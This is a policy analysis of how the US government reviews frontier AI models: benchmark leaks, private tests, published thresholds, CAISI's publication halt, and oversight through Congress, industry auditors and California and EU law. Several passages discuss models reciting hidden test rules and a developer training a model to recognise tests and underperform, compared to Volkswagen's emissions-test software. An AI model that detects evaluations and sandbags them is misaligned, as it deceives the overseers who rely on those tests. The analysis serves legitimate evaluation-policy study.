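The same researchers found signs of leaks in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model. They used Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose grading tests stay hidden from the model while it works. One task requires a four-part harmony but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, Kimi stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the figures are approximate.

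Leading closed models have the problem too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the fix, including the line numbers changed, when given only a task's ID number.

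These studies make it plausible that a developer could train a model to fail a test on purpose, because a model that can recite a test's hidden rules can presumably also recognise the test. None of the studies did this.

### Why a threshold is more fragile than a ranking

Some researchers think contamination does less damage than it appears to. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' results on original and rephrased test questions. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the question should do better on the original.

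The method was checked on 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions. Models trained on the leaked test had an average advantage of about 19 percentage points on the original wording. Two control models trained only on the legitimate material showed essentially no advantage.

Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 publicly released models on each version of the questions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Leaks had apparently raised most scores by similar amounts. In a simulation, the ranking changed meaningfully only when some models gained about 16 points more than others.

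These were older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and the ERNIE result suggests that contamination varies more among recent ones. Even if rankings usually stay accurate, leaks can still distort a review with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 60 and two models that deserve 55 and 65 each gain ten points from leaks, they stay in the right order, but both score above the threshold.

*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Officials deciding whether a model is dangerous need the second figure, and the first is a poor guide to it if the questions have leaked.

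### What private tests gain and lose

Many test designers now keep some of their questions private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a programming benchmark, has 731 public tasks. It publishes only the results for another 276, which come from start-ups' private code. The designers hold back a further 858, which resemble the public tasks but come from different projects, to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

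*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's inflation gap as its score on the public tasks minus its score on a matched set of unreleased tasks. Matching the two sets is hard, because if the private tasks are slightly more difficult, a model whose public score isn't inflated will also show a gap.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) illustrates this uncertainty. It tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Results ranged from a model scoring 9.6 points higher on the public tasks to one scoring 0.8 points higher on the private ones. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks and Anthropic's scored 4.8 points higher. The researchers treated the pattern as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that anyone had trained on the test.

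CAISI also used both public and private tests for its DeepSeek report. One of the private tests was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's score probably dropped by 30 points because PortBench is harder for weaker models, not because of contamination. The score of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini dropped by 32 points, and CAISI didn't blame contamination for the difference. The private test was still very useful, because the four models were within eight points of each other on the public test but 37 points apart on PortBench. An official relying only on the public test would have thought them much more alike than they were.

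Other government projects work similarly. The results of Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, made with CAISI, are public, but the questions are not. Models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%, FedScoop reported. In July, NIST announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

The main drawback of private questions is that outsiders can't find the flawed ones. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and 59.4% had serious flaws, with many rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and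 the company withdrew its recommendation.

Flaws like these could let a model avoid security review even if nobody cheats. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks in the invented benchmark reject every correct answer. A model that solves 80% of the other 70 scores 56 and avoids review. Tests that accept incomplete answers would instead inflate scores, and officials might not notice either problem.

Keeping questions secret also depends on where the test takes place. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it chose, but if testers reach a closed model through its developer's service, the developer could record every question. The August framework reportedly puts models in a high-security government environment, which would help. Edwards reported that CAISI has been working with the nonprofit OpenMined since March on ways to test models while keeping data confidential.

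The evidence favours keeping evaluation tasks secret while they are in use, but not hiding them from everyone forever. Officials could let a few outside specialists with security clearances look for faulty tasks. They could also replace some tasks each year and publish the old ones, except any that reveal intelligence methods. A developer could train on the retired tasks without affecting its score on the new ones, provided the new ones were different enough.

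### What a developer could do with the threshold

Publishing only the threshold carries a different risk, because a developer can aim just below it without seeing any of the questions. In the invented example, the developer would build its own hacking test, estimate that its model would score about 65, and look for a way to lower that score by six points. It might submit an early version and finish training afterwards, or train the model to do worse on anything that looks like a test.

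A published threshold gives developers a reason to make models less dangerous as well as a reason to hide the danger. A developer might permanently remove some of a model's hacking ability, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that would be a success for the policy. But a single score doesn't show whether the developer has reduced the danger or hidden it.

Aiming precisely is hard, however. If the government uses 100 fresh tasks and each is an independent trial, a model with a true success rate of 59% will score 60 or more nearly half the time. To cut that chance to about 3%, the developer would have to lower the rate to 50%, without knowing how its own test compared with the government's.

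Since the review is voluntary, a company has reason to cheat mainly if it wants to avoid the delay without being seen to refuse. A company is more likely to be in that position if the critics are right about unofficial pressure to take part.

The start-up with a June launch would gain the most from publication, but it doesn't need the exact score to plan ahead. OpenAI's public safety policy describes in words what a model at its "Critical" cyber level can do. Officials could similarly say, for example, that they want to see any model that can take over a small company network without human help. They could keep the cut-off score private and spot-check models that score slightly below it.

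The evidence therefore supports publishing a description of the threshold but not the number. Developers would still have to ask the government about doubtful cases, which the June order already allows.

### Publishing results for each model

Publishing evaluation results would help hospitals and banks decide which models to buy, and help defenders prepare for what attackers may soon be able to do. A developer whose model did badly might lose customers. Attackers could use the results to choose the best model for a job, though they could also find out which is best by trying the models once they are on sale.

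The most detailed recent example is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from July 2026. It reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of the 32-step attack in UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, a public test with 41 real flaws from the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

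The institutes published this on July 23, a week after the model went on sale and shortly before its weights were due to be released. That gave defenders a little time to act on the warning.

The text gives the American models' range and code-execution results only as group averages. The institutes tested those models with some safeguards turned off, so the averages show that even such results can be published without identifying which company's model did best. A similar average wouldn't help a hospital choose between two products, but Congress could use it to see how quickly hacking ability was growing.

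UK AISI has also published results for named models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives scores from outside testers. There is no public report that any of these disclosures led to an attack. This is only modest evidence that publishing is safe, because an attacker wouldn't reveal that he had used published results to choose a model.

Test-gaming is a more realistic worry. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had a published score of 74.7 in November. Much of the rise may be real, and differences in setup may account for some of it. But ExploitBench is public, and the newer model shows signs of having learned the hidden rules of another benchmark. Nobody has shown that the ExploitBench answers leaked. Testing the model on similar flaws that aren't public would be the way to find out.

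Publishing a score doesn't cause this problem if the questions stay private. For released models, the evidence supports publishing scores by subject, the test conditions and the main weaknesses of the safeguards. Working jailbreaks and attack instructions should stay private until the developer has fixed the weaknesses they exploit, and perhaps indefinitely for open-weight models.

### Banks, cars and software flaws

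Other public bodies have had to decide how much of a test to reveal. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual stress test to see whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It publishes the hypothetical recession scenario before the test and each bank's projected losses afterwards. Those losses help determine how much capital each bank must hold, but for years the Fed published only some information about the models that calculate them.

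In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing full documentation of its supervisory stress test models every year and inviting comments on the scenarios and on major changes to the models (*Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). It argued that banks could then plan better and lend more.

One of its governors, Michael Barr, voted against the plan. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that disclosure would allow "gaming by banks" and turn the test into an "ossified exercise". A bank that knows the formula can move its money into assets whose risk the formula underestimates.

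The board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). It is too early to tell whether Barr was right. All the large banks passed in 2026, but they had also passed before, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests show that an agency can publish results for named companies while keeping part of its method secret. The Federal Reserve can also announce the test scenario in advance, because a bank's losses depend on the loans it holds. The NSA can't safely do the same with its tasks, because a developer that had them could change its model's answers without changing the model's abilities. The two cases also differ because the law requires banks to take the test, and a foreign intelligence service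 would gain little from the formula for mortgage losses.

Crash tests are even more open. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, publishes detailed procedures for its tests and a star rating for each model. In its frontal test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour. Carmakers design for that test, and passengers benefit, because a car that protects a dummy in the test will usually protect a person in a similar crash.

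This works because a car body can't detect that it is being tested, but software sometimes can. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model that recognises a test is much more like those diesels than like a car in a crash test, so the example of crash tests supports publishing the method and results of AI evaluations but not the exact tasks.

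The closest precedent involves the NSA itself. When a US agency discovers a software flaw, the government must decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for spying and law enforcement. In November 2017 the White House published a charter for those decisions, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*. It names the agencies that take part and assigns the NSA to run the secretariat. It also lists what officials should consider, such as how widely people use the product and how likely someone else is to find the flaw, but the flaws under discussion stay secret.

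The August framework could follow this pattern of public rules and often secret cases. But the charter is an imperfect precedent because it covers flaws the government already knows about, so officials don't have to persuade a company to hand anything over. It also allows exceptions, and outsiders can't check most of the decisions against the published criteria. A developer can retrain a model to fall below a threshold, while a software flaw can't be rewritten to fit the charter's criteria. That is a reason to keep the NSA's cut-off score private, but not the rules on which officials take part, how they store a model and who settles a dispute.

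## Whether outsiders can hold the reviewers to account

Published rules would help only if somebody outside the review could use them to challenge a bad decision. Holding the reviewers to account means being able to find out what they decided and why, question the decision and get an answer, and impose a consequence if the answer is poor. People can have one of these abilities without the others. A newspaper reader who learned that the NSA had declined to review a dangerous model couldn't make the agency explain why. A congressional committee could cut the agency's budget, but its members would be guessing whether the cut was deserved if they didn't know how the agency had judged any model.

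CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing office, used to give outsiders their best view of how the government judges models, so changes there matter more than its size suggests.

### What CAISI has published since June

About a week after Trump signed the June order, unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The Journal's article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI went on testing models internally. In the reply quoted in the article, the White House praised Cairncross and described a "whole-of-government effort" but didn't address the instruction.

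CAISI still published some work during the halt. It released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17 (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026) and a joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 six days later. It published another assessment, of GLM-5.3, on September 17, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the office "has stopped publishing its research".

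All three of those models are Chinese. CAISI doesn't appear to have published an assessment of an American closed model since the instruction, although it has used American models for comparison. In late 2024, under its original name, it did publish joint reports with its British counterpart on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In practice, the halt seems to have hidden findings about the kind of model that the August framework covers.

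The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. In his August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited reporting that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish such findings "as appropriate".

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the earliest congressional letter about the halt. On June 26, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The later reports serve businesses choosing among Chinese models, but nobody has said publicly whether his letter prompted them.

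Outsiders can check what CAISI does publish about open-weight models, because they can run the same models. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. In Irregular's tests, it did better than any previous openly available model, completing three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for its own Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but its results are consistent with the other two.

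Outsiders can't test an unreleased American model, and they can test a released closed model only with its safeguards on. The public therefore depends on testers who have special access and are willing to publish, as UK AISI has been. In spring 2026 it published its cyber results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Americans have sometimes learned more about an American model from the British government than from their own, which is one more reason UK AISI's temporary loss of access mattered.

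### Money and directors

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times, with more than three times the staff. The British institute's own figure is £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is closer to the higher ratio.

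A shortage of money affects accountability as well as the tests. Writing up an evaluation so that other people can check it takes staff time, and an office with too few testers will probably start on the next model before writing up the last one.

Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He was answering Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind a bill to write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, with $20 million a year for the office. Obernolte thought the office needed closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that much because he couldn't yet say exactly what CAISI would require.

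The office has also had three leaders since April. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days before the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without explaining it. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify reports that the White House had forced out Fall too, though he also wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since, and the Associated Press found in November that the office still had no permanent director.

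### Closer to the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the publication that, because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier.

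In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. The informal reporting may be the same arrangement or a wider one. The reporting line became even harder to follow on November 19, when the administration announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Nobody has said publicly whether CAISI's staff now answer to her.

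Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress the office's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But an informal chain of command makes such interference harder to discover, because Congress can't easily tell who gave an instruction or whom to call as a witness.

Others think the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June partly support this view. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced it off the market, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the office's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. No one in government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. If its researchers thought highly of Anthropic's safeguards, as the company says, a director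 the president listened to might have prevented the shutdown.

Testers can also be close to political leaders and still publish their results. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, advises the British prime minister on AI, and her institute still publishes results for named models. The problem for CAISI is that one of the White House offices it is moving closer to reportedly told it to stop publishing. More influence would help its testers be heard inside government, but it wouldn't help outsiders learn what they said. Congress sets CAISI's budget, and so far CAISI has only an official's supportive words and a bill that hasn't become law.

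### Congress has asked, but few officials have answered

On August 3, five Democratic senators sent the administration the *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, which contained nine sets of questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators asked, among other things, which officials judge a model's risk, how a company can submit technical evidence or appeal, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what legal authority officials have when they ask a developer to change a model while raising the possibility of export controls.

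Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, gave Lutnick until September 1 to explain the changes at CAISI. By early December, there appears to have been no public official reply to his letter, the senators' letter or Budd's letter. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISI in November.

Hearings have produced more than letters. Kratsios conceded in person that CAISI needed money, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control office, had to defend the action against Anthropic under questioning. One reason is that a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses if its majority agrees, while nobody has to answer a letter from individual members of Congress.

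Democrats will have a majority in both chambers from January 2027. Senator Ed Markey has already joked that new forests will be needed to print all the subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues. It is unclear which committee would lead. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction.

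Officials can contest congressional subpoenas for months, during which the companies may release several more models. Members of Congress can read classified material, but they can't repeat it to voters. Still, Congress is the only outside body that can, without a new law, compel testimony, question the witness and then withhold money.

### What a judge would need

Courts can impose firm consequences, but only if someone challenges a decision. The June order creates no right to sue, so a plaintiff would most likely use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary actions by federal agencies.

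A court challenge works best when an agency has put its decision in writing. A judge could examine the Defense Department's formal decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Lutnick's June directive was a letter that a customer could challenge. If an official phones a developer and suggests a change to a model, a court has little to examine and the developer has little reason to complain. The senators evidently had this in mind when they asked how the administration keeps records of such requests under the laws on federal records and freedom of information.

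CAISI's move could make its officials even harder to hold to account, because some White House offices that only advise the president are exempt from both the Administrative Procedure Act and the Freedom of Information Act. Whether the two laws cover CAISI's officials will depend on which office they join and how much authority they have there.

Protect Democracy is suing for the release of the August framework and is not seeking a penalty. Officials have not claimed that the framework is classified, so to withhold it they would probably have to rely on a different exemption, such as the one for trade secrets. They might succeed in withholding parts of the text. A court is more likely to order them to release a redacted document than to decide whether the review it describes is any good.

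### Experts without access, voters without information

Outside experts are best able to judge whether a test is any good. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an evaluator could miss a serious mistake in an earlier step. Kapoor can criticize published tests for this, but nobody outside the review can tell whether the NSA's classified tests have the same flaw.

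The public has even less information, though it can impose the largest consequence. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. An election can change who oversees the reviewers, but it is a poor way to correct a particular review. Few voters could have had a view on how the government tested GPT-6 Astra, because officials published nothing about the testing.

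### The Accord's four layers

With so little access to the government's review, outsiders may look to other arrangements that produce information about the same models. The newest in Washington is the Accord that six companies signed on September 29. It relies on four layers of supervision, all within the company or hired by it. On December 3, the White House and the signatories set dates for them, which Reuters reported:

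| Layer | Job | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor whether models behave as intended and stop them from entering systems in unexpected ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Monitor model safety from outside the company | December 31, 2026 |
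| Independent board committee | Review whether the company is complying with the Accord | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

Outsiders can check whether the companies meet the dates. If Meta has no auditor on January 1, for example, a reporter can ask why. The companies also agreed to announce their process for internal controls. But the White House's December statement, as Reuters reported it, didn't require anyone to publish an auditor's findings or a committee's review, and it set no penalty for missing a date.

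Sanger notes that the Accord goes further than Biden's 2023 commitments in that the companies promised to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle if they see something going wrong. The value of this promise depends on whom the experts can tell. An expert who can report only to the company's board does nothing for the public, and might not help officials much either.

Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other", but as of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested an arrangement that would give officials more power over developers. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said in an interview that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement.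 He also pointed to existing product liability laws. Kupor didn't say what would happen if the officials themselves did a poor job.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories have already brought outsiders in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15), Anthropic announced that six staff members of the nonprofit METR had received access much like an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

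OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay may be harmless if it lets the company fix a flaw, but after a month a customer could already have decided whether to buy the model.

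Redactions matter less if evaluators can tell readers how the hidden material affected their judgment. METR did this on October 20 in a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and said that examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The US government has published nothing like this about any of its own reviews under the June order.

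An evaluator who finds something seriously wrong has less power than a bank examiner. Bank examiners work for the government, which can punish a bank. METR can publish a damaging report, but it can't stop a release, and Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role was left for government testing if the largest companies were also being encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers can draw on classified knowledge of attacks. But METR's staff can't tell the public whether those testers used that knowledge well.

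### What California and the European Union require

California relies on law instead of a company's invitation. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models above its computing threshold to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

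Other information goes only to officials. Developers send their regular summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through California's records law, though from 2027 the office must produce a yearly anonymized account of incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

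*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In November, California was still working out important details, including how much companies must say in their plans and how officials should sort through incident reports. The law requires companies to disclose information, but outsiders won't know how useful this requirement is until the state checks a company's account against other evidence.

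The European Union asks companies to tell officials more. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Those who sign it give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework, and normally a detailed report on each model before putting it on the European market. They also report serious incidents, within as little as two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

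The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive details. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the European Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to demand information from these developers, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

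These rules could indirectly help expose a poor American review. Suppose US testers raised no objection to a model, but its developer's report to the AI Office described a serious weakness that the model already had when they tested it. European officials would have reason to doubt the American tests, but they couldn't make the NSA explain the discrepancy. Because much of the report would be confidential, the public might not learn about the discrepancy either.

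### Which ability each substitute restores

All of these arrangements supervise developers, so the table lists abilities to hold a company to account. None of them gives an outsider the right to ask the NSA director why a model did or didn't count as a covered frontier model.

| Substitute | What it restores | What it leaves missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Some knowledge, through public dates and announced controls; questioning by auditors and boards | Public findings and any stated penalty |
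| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Expert questioning, and public knowledge subject to narrow redactions | Power to stop a release or punish the company |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Expert questioning within an agreed scope; public knowledge, possibly redacted or late | Power to stop a release or punish the company |
| California's SB 53 | Public knowledge of plans and model reports; fines, if the attorney general sues | Public access to internal-use and incident reports, and any right for residents to demand an explanation |
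| EU code and AI Act | Detailed knowledge, questioning and penalties, all mainly for European officials | Full public access to the reports, and any authority over US reviewers |
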